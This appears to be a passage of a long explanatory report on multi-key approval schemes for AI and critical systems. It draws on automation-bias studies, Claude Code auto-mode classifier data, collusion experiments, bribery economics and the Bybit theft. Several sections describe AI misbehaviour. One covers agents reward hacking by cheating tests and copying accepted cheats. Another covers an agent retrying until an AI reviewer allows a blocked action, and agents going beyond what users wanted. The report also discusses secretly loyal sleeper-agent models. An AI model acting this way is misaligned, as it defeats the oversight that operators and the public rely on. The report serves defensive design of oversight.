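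Bunn examined the numbers behind this argument in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would lower it by a percentage of its current level, such as 15% or 5%. The next table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

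| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to catching harmful actions under a unanimity rule. A second key helps in every column. Whether further keys help depends on how much people shirk, and Bunn found no public data on that for guards. Bunn pointed out that facilities around the world employ large guard forces, which would be strange if effectiveness collapsed at six guards.

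Adding guards can even make each one more effective. Guards at some American power plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. Likewise, a key holder who is afraid to be the only one refusing might find it easier to refuse alongside others.

Bunn suggested measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. Like tests with deliberately flawed proposals, such exercises would tend to hide shirking, because guards know they are being tested.

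### When people approve what an AI proposes

The guards each rely on colleagues with the same job, whereas a person in a joint scheme may rely on the machine whose proposals they are supposed to check.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether radiologists defer to AI, by having 27 of them classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and about 45% for the most experienced.

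Coding agents provide evidence on a much larger scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests in early figures from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer might approve 97% of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve certain commands automatically.

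To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request on the screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

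The company compared the testers with an AI reviewer, part of a feature called auto mode, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the AI missed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the AI would therefore have added little protection, since 110 dangerous commands would have gone through, compared with 116 if the AI had decided alone.

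Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if customers can leave it running, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about, and they might have been more careful with their own files. The drop over the course of a session is harder to attribute to either of these factors, and it matters more for a scheme that asks the same engineer to approve dozens of actions a night.

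People also seem to review a request more carefully when it gives them something to think about. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action. Some of those users probably wanted a different approach rather than thinking the plan was dangerous, but the rejections show that people were reading. The grid operator might get more independent judgment by asking the engineer to approve a whole plan for dealing with an intruder than by asking about each command.

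### What the AI reviewers miss

Replacing a tired human with an AI reviewer changes which errors get through. Auto mode allows some harmless actions automatically and sends the rest to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each one. The first stage gives a quick answer and is tuned to block when in doubt. A second stage then reasons through anything the first has flagged. Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions:

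| Actions tested | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through more harmful actions. That trade-off is reasonable for a programmer who would otherwise turn off the checks, but it would be a bad one for launching a missile. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Anthropic recommends that people still review important changes to working systems.

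False blocks do little harm here because the agent can try a safer route. It asks a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This avoids the gridlock of an ordinary veto but gives a determined agent several attempts to find an action the reviewer will allow.

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the AI reviewer recognized the danger but deferred to a human approval that it wrongly believed the user had given. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" proposed code changes, and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. If a person approves because the AI seems confident, and the AI approves because the person seems to have consented, they can let through an action that neither has judged acceptable.

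### A false report during a war

Deference can also spread through an organization once somebody turns an AI's answer into an official document. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

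The report was false. The Global Times's *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of CNN's story, adds that the plans involved sending armed troops aboard and that US aircraft had already taken off. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials rechecked the intelligence and found that the central claim came from a chatbot an analyst had used to produce the report.

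CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the military had not commented when the Global Times published its summary. If the account is right, several people acted on the report before anyone checked the source of its main claim. Their approvals could not be independent checks of that claim, because they all relied on the same document. The late review succeeded because someone checked the evidence behind the claim.

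The Global Times also quotes social media users who argue that the military was blaming AI for a weakness in its own analysis. They cite the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq. The objection is fair, because a rumor started by a person can pass through the same chain of approvals, but AI makes it much easier to produce a convincing report with no source.

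### Two people can be more corrupt than one

Unlike deference, collusion is deliberate. Many organizations try to prevent corruption with the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision. An honest second person can refuse a corrupt deal, but two people can also encourage each other to accept one.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, compared individuals with pairs in a bribery experiment and found that requiring joint decisions increased corruption. The pairs exchanged messages while deciding, and arguments for making money tended to displace concern for the people corruption would harm. This is a reason for caution about joint deliberation, but it applies less to a scheme in which two key holders decide separately and cannot talk to each other.

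People can also collude without discussing it. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi paired participants for a dice game. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw the report, then rolled privately and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each participant received that number of euros, and otherwise neither received anything. Honest pairs would match about one time in six. The pairs in the experiment reported matches nearly five times as often, and about 50% more often than individuals who rolled twice and reported alone.

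The second participant could lie to produce a match, and the first could help by reporting a six, which made a match worth the most. Neither needed to suggest cheating openly. An engineer and a head of security could similarly come to approve each other's requests without agreeing to do so.

Breaking the link between the two participants' payments reduced the most blatant lying. In the earlier example where outages count against the bonuses of both the engineer and the head of security, the operator could therefore, as a precaution, pay at least one of them in a way that doesn't depend on outages.

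A later meta-analysis, *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), combined 123 results covering almost 11,000 participants. People lied more as a task went on, when their partners lied, when the rewards were larger and when no third party suffered. The last finding is mildly reassuring for dangerous decisions, which usually have obvious victims. Lying was also less common in field studies than in laboratories, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate how readily real key holders would collude.

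Lying grew over time, which complicates the earlier argument that repeated dealings help veto holders cooperate. Parties in a government may learn from such dealings to trade concessions fairly, but two key holders may also learn to overlook each other's misconduct. Changing the pairs regularly should make this harder, although each new pair would have less experience of working together in an emergency.

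### How cheating spreads among AI agents

AI agents can also influence one another's behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a task's test to get credit without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognizes the test's questions and returns the expected answers.

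In the first experiment, 720 agents worked alone on versions of 20 problems, some of which had a faulty test or two tests that contradicted each other. Some agents saw only the problem. Others also saw a working cheat, presented as anonymous code, as a teammate's accepted submission, or as an accepted submission with a higher score. In the second experiment, teams of four or 16 agents worked through 17 problems in three rounds. After each round, a shared record showed what every teammate had submitted and whether the test had accepted it.

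Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the habit carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those connected to a cheating agent cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Marking a cheat as rejected did little to stop it from spreading, so agents seem to have picked up the idea of cheating from the record, not only the knowledge that it was rewarded.

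Vaid also varied where the cheat came from and how many teammates had used it. Most of the experiments used a single model, so the details may not hold for others. But one experiment tested other models, and the study included six leading models overall.

These agents were doing the work and held no authorization keys, and their behavior was closer to imitation than to collusion. But the effect on a scheme could be similar. Suppose the grid's checking AI reads a log of past decisions, including a proposal that passed because its author had learned to satisfy the checklist without making the change safe. Other agents could copy the trick, and the checking AI might learn to treat it as normal.

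A veto would stop a proposal, but other agents could still learn from it if they saw the log. An operator should therefore probably hide refused proposals from the agents that write new ones, but let people inspect them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe other cases in which bad behavior spread among agents without anyone planning it.

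### Keeping judgments separate

The simplest protection, and the one researchers have tested most directly, is to have key holders decide before they see one another's decisions. In *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, people who voted in turn used what they could infer from earlier votes, while those who voted at the same time did not reliably work out what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. Secret simultaneous votes therefore reduce ordinary deference, and in practice people may not reason strategically enough to bring it back.

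Following an earlier vote can be reasonable, since the first voter may know something useful, but a third approval then adds little evidence to the first two. A scheme can get both independent judgments and shared information by recording a private decision from each key holder, letting them share their evidence, and then asking for a final decision. If the engineer changes from refusing to approving after seeing the AI's answer, the operator will at least know. This takes longer, so it suits approving a software update better than responding to an attack that is already damaging transformers.

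Giving key holders different evidence also helps. Anthropic's AI reviewer sees only the user's messages and the actions the coding agent wants to take. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. The reviewer did worse in tests when the developers also showed it the agent's explanations and tool results. But without the tool results, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent found a file name or invented it.

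The test involved AI reviewers of coding agents, and people might respond differently, but the same principle would still be useful in the control room. The engineer could call the software supplier while the checking AI examines the network log, with neither reading the other's conclusion first. But if an attacker can alter both sources, keeping the key holders apart won't stop them from making the same mistake.

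Asking for reasons has some experimental support too. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Those held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors from relying on the aid. The study did not test the written reasons that an authorization scheme might require. A busy engineer could copy the AI's explanation into the form, and an AI can write a plausible reason for almost any decision.

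A better form would ask for information that isn't in the proposal, such as what the key holder checked and what finding would have led them to refuse. The operator could later compare these answers with what happened. Requiring a reason only for refusals would be a mistake because it would make approving easier than refusing.

A unanimous vote can also be a sign that key holders aren't judging separately. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that when judges may be under someone's control, a unanimous conviction can be weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction with one dissent, because the dissent shows that at least one judge was free to disagree. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, traditionally acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

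A grid operator couldn't adopt that rule, because everyone should approve most good updates. But if three key holders agree on hundreds of updates in a row, the operator could test them with a deliberately flawed one, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies.

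## Do more vetoes make capture harder?

Hiding a flawed update among the real ones can expose a key holder who has stopped checking, but it is less likely to expose one who checks every update carefully and then does what an intruder has paid them to do. Adding more keys, an obvious defense against this kind of capture, makes only one of the intruder's possible aims harder to achieve under a unanimity rule.

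### What an attacker has to control

Under a unanimity rule, an attacker must control every key to force a harmful action but only one to stop a good action. Suppose there are three keys, and an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. The chance of capturing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, while the chance of capturing at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27.1%.

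| Rule | Chance of forcing an approval | Chance of forcing a block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 key | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring three approvals instead of one greatly reduces an attacker's chance of getting the grid operator to install a harmful update. But it nearly triples the chances of an intruder who is already inside a substation and wants a refusal, which would keep the substation connected. A two-of-three rule does better than a single approval against both attackers, though a forced approval is 28 times as likely as it is when all three must approve.

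Adding a poorly protected key has mixed effects too. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of capturing the engineer's key and a 10% chance of capturing the head of security's. Adding a third key with a 30% chance of capture would cut the risk of a forced approval from 0.2% to 0.06%, but raise the risk of a forced block from about 12% to 38%. An attacker with a limited budget who wanted a block would target the weak key.

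### Vetoes as tolls

Bribery is one way to capture a key, and it can become too expensive if enough people have to be paid. Suppose a software company would earn 10 units from selling the grid operator a bad update, and each key holder would approve it for a bribe of 3. Bribing three key holders would cost 9 and leave a profit of 1. Bribing four would cost 12, so the company would give up.

Gehlbach and Malesky (2010), in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, make a formal argument of this kind about governments. Special interests sometimes prefer an inefficient, partial reform. For example, a manager who can buy oil at a controlled domestic price and sell it abroad at the world price wants the government to free exports but not domestic prices. In the model, additional veto players weaken such interests, so more vetoes can lead to more reform. Additional veto players also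 make a later government less likely to reverse the reform. The paper reports supporting evidence from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

Their 2007 draft, *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, offers another possible explanation for their evidence. In yearly reform ratings for 24 postcommunist countries, having more veto players was associated with more change while the old socialist system was still largely in place, and with less change after the initial reforms. The draft attributed this to the power to propose. A new veto player who wants more reform than the others and has the power to propose it can move policy further than the others would have moved it alone. In the filter example, the engineer alone would choose a setting of 4, but an AI with the power to propose could get almost 8. This can happen without anyone resisting a bribe, so a link between vetoes and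 reform doesn't by itself show that vetoes make capture harder.

Keefer (2001), in *Banking crises and the effect of political checks and balances*, adds voters to the argument. In the model, the politicians who hold vetoes split whatever an interest group pays them, but each keeps the full satisfaction of holding office. Voters decide how large a favor to tolerate and remove politicians who grant a larger one. If voters tolerate too little, the politicians will take as much as they can in one term and leave. Assuming that the group's profit grows in proportion to the favor, the smallest favor voters can hold politicians to, as a share of the largest possible one, is:

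(1 − δ) − δ × n × (R − V) ÷ (α × M)

Here n is the number of veto players and M is what the largest favor would earn the interest group. Politicians receive a share α of the group's profit. R is what office is worth to each of them apart from bribes, V is what a private career would be worth, and δ is how much they value the next term relative to this one.

Suppose δ is 0.7, α is 0.5 and office is worth 5 more than a private career. If M is 100, voters must tolerate 23% of the largest favor with one veto player and only 9% with three. If M is 1,000, the figures are 29% and 28%. Splitting the bribe three ways makes a modest deal unattractive but hardly matters when the total is very large, which is discouraging for a scheme that guards something as valuable as an army. And if politicians would be better off in private careers than in office, adding veto players leads to larger favors.

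An interest group doesn't have to pay every veto holder if it already has what it wants and needs only to keep it. Keefer considers a favor that continues unless every veto player agrees to end it. If the politicians don't collude, the group can pay just one of them to refuse, and the number of vetoes makes almost no difference. In the grid example, a supplier could stop the operator from cancelling a bad contract by bribing only one key holder.

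### Vetoes for sale

A veto holder can also sell their consent. An official who can stop a business from opening can demand a bribe to allow it, and each additional veto gives another official the same power. Shleifer and Vishny developed this idea in *Corruption* (1993). When officials set their bribes independently, each ignores the bribes that the others lose when the total becomes more than some businesses will pay.

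The effect is easy to see on a road with several checkpoints. Suppose all trucks would travel if passage were free, and each extra unit of bribes keeps 1% of them at home, so a total of 100 would stop all traffic. If the officers at each checkpoint choose the bribe that earns them the most, the results are:

| Independent checkpoints | Bribe at each | Total per trip | Trips that still take place |
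|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A single boss who controlled every checkpoint would charge 50 in total, however many there were. The independent officers therefore charge drivers more than the boss would and earn less between them.

*The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) tested this on roads to and from Aceh, an Indonesian province where a civil war had just ended. Local surveyors rode along on 304 truck trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. The payments averaged about $40 a trip, or 13% of its cost. Drivers usually handed over a little cash or a packet or two of cigarettes at each checkpoint without discussion. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 such payments.

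Under the peace agreement, the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh, and many checkpoints closed. On one route, the number of stops a truck made inside the province fell from about 30 to two or three by the end of the study. But officers farther along the route, in a neighboring province where no troops had left, began charging more. Olken and Barron estimate that closing 80% of the checkpoints on the two routes they studied reduced drivers' payments at checkpoints by only 51%.

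By that estimate, passing five times as many checkpoints cost only about twice as much in total. The software company example, in which each additional key holder demanded another 3 units, therefore probably exaggerates how fast the total rises. People who sell approvals may accept less when the buyer has many others to pay.

Weigh stations are a closer match to an authorization scheme because their attendants are supposed to stop dangerous trucks. In the study, 84% of trucks were more than 5% over the weight limit, and attendants ticketed only 3% of these. Nearly all the others paid a bribe and drove on. Each route had two weigh stations, but a second official adds little safety if both sell approvals. The bribe rose by about $0.36 for each extra ton, which gave drivers a slight reason to carry less. But two thirds of the trucks that were not overweight also had to pay.

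The two theories use much the same arithmetic and differ mainly in who is paying. A high total price for approvals protects the public when a company wants to sell the grid a bad update, but it is extortion when an honest company wants to sell a good one, and may cause a false block. In both cases, the total rises with the number of key holders only if they set their prices separately. Olken and Barron's comparison of districts within Aceh suggests that officers there set theirs separately. Key holders who sold their approvals as a group could charge whatever a single seller would, so adding a fourth would not raise the price.

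The order of approvals can also matter. On the route where most of the checkpoints closed, bribes were about 16% higher at the end of a trip than at the beginning. An officer near the destination can ask for more because the driver has a nearly finished trip to lose and no more bribes to pay. The other route showed no clear pattern, perhaps because officers there could not tell how far a truck was going. A grid operator could remove this advantage by collecting all approvals at the same time, so that no key holder knows they are the last.

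### What studies of countries found

Several researchers have tested whether countries with more vetoes have less corruption, and their results conflict.

In *Unpacking Corruption*, Bagashka used surveys of firms in postcommunist countries from 1999, 2002 and 2005. The study separates state capture, in which firms pay to shape laws, from bureaucratic corruption, in which they pay the officials who apply them. Countries with more veto players had less state capture, but their number made no significant difference to bureaucratic corruption. The toll theory predicts this, because a firm that wants to buy a law has to get it past every veto player, while a firm that bribes a tax inspector doesn't need their approval.

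Keefer (2001) studied how governments responded to banking crises. A government can give public money to failing banks or let insolvent ones stay open. Both mainly help the banks' owners at the public's expense. Governments with more veto players gave less money and were less likely to let insolvent banks stay open, though the effect was weak when a lot of money was at stake, as Keefer's model predicts.

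Six years later, Keefer (2007), in *Elections, Special Interests, and Financial Crisis*, found that checks and balances had no effect on how governments responded to financial crises. Governments chosen in competitive elections stepped in sooner and gave banks less, by 10% to 20% of a year's national output. Keefer argues that vetoes reduce politicians' incentive to do favors but also slow the response to a crisis, and that the two effects cancel out. That may be right, but the result would look the same if vetoes did neither. Gandrud and Hallerberg, in *When all is said and done*, later updated Keefer's work on elections with revised data and warned that the costs of recent crises were probably still not settled.

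The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Legislative Vetoes and Corruption* (Heller, Kyriacou and Roca-Sagalés, 2014), which covers up to 97 countries between 1984 and 2005. Its index of formal checks combines twelve features of each country's constitution, such as the number of legislative chambers and whether the executive has a veto. A check counts for less if someone can punish whoever uses it, for example by dissolving the legislature. The paper's main measure of corruption is a score from 0 to 6 that experts at a risk-rating company give each country.

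Countries with stronger formal checks had more corruption. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a typical difference between countries, was associated with a score 0.34 points lower, where lower scores mean more corruption. The result held among 65 democracies alone and when the researchers accounted for income, press freedom and whether the country had a president. A published version, *Institutional checks and corruption* (2016), reports the same relationship in 84 countries.

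Constitutions rarely change, so the study mostly compares countries with each other instead of following one country as it gains or loses a veto. Brazil, Colombia and the Dominican Republic have some of the strongest formal checks, and Finland has some of the weakest. These countries differ in many ways that a regression may not capture. The corruption scores also record experts' beliefs, which don't always match what happens.

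Pavao, in *Veto Players and Corruption*, likewise found that Latin American and European countries with more veto players had more perceived corruption and more corruption scandals. But some of the extra scandals could be a sign that the vetoes are working, because a country where rivals hold vetoes may have more people with both the knowledge and the motive to expose a bribe. Pavao presents the findings as a starting point for further research.

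### Allies and rivals

Whether the veto holders want to stop one another could explain why these results differ. Heller and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely see corruption, so the other participants in a decision are best placed to notice it. A rival gains by exposing it, but an ally who exposes it may bring down a government they both belong to, and could instead stay silent and ask for a share.

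Their data fit this account. More formal checks went with more corruption, and greater ideological distance between the main parties went with less, although the effect of distance was about half as large. Pavao also found less perceived corruption where veto players were further apart, but no significant link between distance and scandals. Neither result quite settles whether the same veto does harm among allies and good among rivals. The main regressions by Heller and colleagues don't test this directly because they estimate the effects of checks and of rivalry separately.

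The studies also measure vetoes differently. Two widely used measures consider which parties hold the vetoes, and one falls to zero if a single party controls them all. The index of formal checks ignores parties, and it correlates with those two measures at only 0.06 and 0.10. When Heller and colleagues tried the two party-based measures on their own data, neither had a significant effect on corruption. They suggest that such measures mix a harmful influence with a helpful one.

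This complicates Tsebelis's absorption rule. A veto holder who wants the same policy as the others can still demand something in return for a signature, as the parties in Thailand's coalition could. If the head of security and the engineer report to the same manager and depend on the same bonus, giving the head of security a key may add a second person to share a bribe with. The electricity regulator, or a neighboring operator that would suffer from a bad update, would have a reason to speak up if it held a key.

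Rival veto holders, however, refuse more often for reasons of their own, and a bribed refusal is hard to spot among many honest ones. Rivals are therefore better suited to guarding actions such as a nuclear first strike, where wrongly approving is far worse than wrongly refusing.

### Who controls an AI's key

An AI key holder has no use for a bribe, but other people have power over it that nobody has over a human key holder. At least four parties might be able to decide how it uses its key:

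| Who | Could force an approval by | Could force a block by |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trains the model | Training it to approve certain actions | Training it to refuse them |
| Whoever installs updates | Installing a model that approves | Installing one that refuses |
| Whoever runs the computers | Changing what it reads or the answer it sends | Switching it off |
| Whoever writes its instructions | Telling it to trust a certain source | Telling it to distrust everyone |

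The same company may fill all four roles. In that case, adding an AI key protects the operator from a bribed engineer but gives the company a veto over whatever the operator does.

Forethought's report on coups describes a particularly worrying version of this, in which an AI is secretly loyal to one person or a small group. It would behave well in tests and ordinary work while covertly advancing their interests. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their goals until they can act on them. According to the report, the greatest danger comes from leaders inside AI companies. A chief executive whose staff were mostly obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until a loyal system ended up in the military.

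Testing veto holders with a deliberately flawed update can catch a bored engineer who approves everything, but it would probably not expose a secretly loyal AI, which might refuse every flawed update except the one its master wanted. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training data and training code as well as the finished model, and that AI companies keep their security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

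The earlier figures show why several providers would help. Suppose the engineer and two checking AIs hold the grid's three keys, and an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each person or model. If both AIs run on the same company's model, the attacker can capture them together. The chance of a forced approval under unanimity is then 1%, the same as with one AI key, rather than the 0.1% it would be if the attacker had to capture each AI separately.

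A two-of-three rule is more dangerous in this situation. Whoever controls the model holds two keys and can approve any action without the engineer, so the chance of a forced approval rises from 2.8% to 10%. The company that makes the model could also force an approval without attacking anybody. Separate thresholds for people and AI systems would prevent this, but the company could still block every action if the rule required at least one AI's approval.

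Models sold by two different companies may still depend on the same supplier. Both companies might rent computers from the same cloud provider, which could switch off both models at once. They might also build on the same underlying model or use a third company's AI agents to write their training code. Either way, a hidden loyalty could enter both models. The trust-domain method from the first section can help here if the analyst traces each model back to its training instead of stopping at the company that sells it.

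An operator could also reduce a supplier's power by running the model on its own computers and testing every update before installing it. This would stop the supplier from changing the model remotely, but it could not remove a loyalty already in the model. It would also move control to the operator's administrators. In an army, that could defeat the purpose of an AI key meant to refuse a coup, since the general's staff might install the updates. As with replacing the model, somebody outside the chain of command would have to approve any update.

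### A supplier's influence in court

The US military and the AI company Anthropic have been fighting in court over how much influence a supplier may have. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a threat to military systems.

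Two courts reached different conclusions in 2026, though under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the company had asked all of the court's judges to reconsider. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

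The dispute is about limits on how the military may use a model, and no Claude model held a key. But an AI key would raise the same issue more acutely. The influence that worried the majority would also let a supplier build in a refusal that a commander could not easily remove. If a government wants an AI to be able to refuse an illegal order, it has to let someone other than the commander decide how the AI behaves, and it has to choose who that should be.

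The California ruling points to another route to capture. A government that can punish a supplier may be able to influence every key that runs on the supplier's models without tampering with the models. Buying from two companies gives less protection against this if the same government can threaten both. Buying from companies in different countries might help, but then a foreign government could pressure one of them.

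### When every signer sees the same false screen

An attacker can sometimes succeed without capturing the key holders. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a digital wallet that required several people to sign each payment. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from it. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

All the signers used wallet software from the same outside supplier, and the attackers had tampered with it. Any signer could have refused, but none had a reason to, because the software displayed what looked like a routine transfer. They were actually approving a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers had not taken bribes, and the attackers did not need to steal their keys.

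The calculation at the start of this section assumes that an attacker has to capture each key separately. At Bybit, capturing the shared display was enough. As with the forged test results in the earlier software example, more keys don't help against an attacker who can deceive every key holder at once. If there is a 2% chance of that, the risk of a forced approval with three keys rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

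An AI key could help in such a case, but only if the AI gets its information by another route, since an AI reading the same screen would have seen the same routine transfer. If it had worked out the effect of the raw transaction, as Blockaid's *Cosigner* does by simulating it, it might have detected that the signers were about to hand over the wallet. A person with a separate device and software from another supplier could make the same check.

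The grid operator could apply this to software updates by having the engineer read the update on the control room's system while the checking AI examines the file that the substations will install. Both approvals should cover the same cryptographic fingerprint, so that any difference between the two versions stops the update. An attacker who tampered only with the engineer's screen could then cause a false block, which would leave the substations running the old software.
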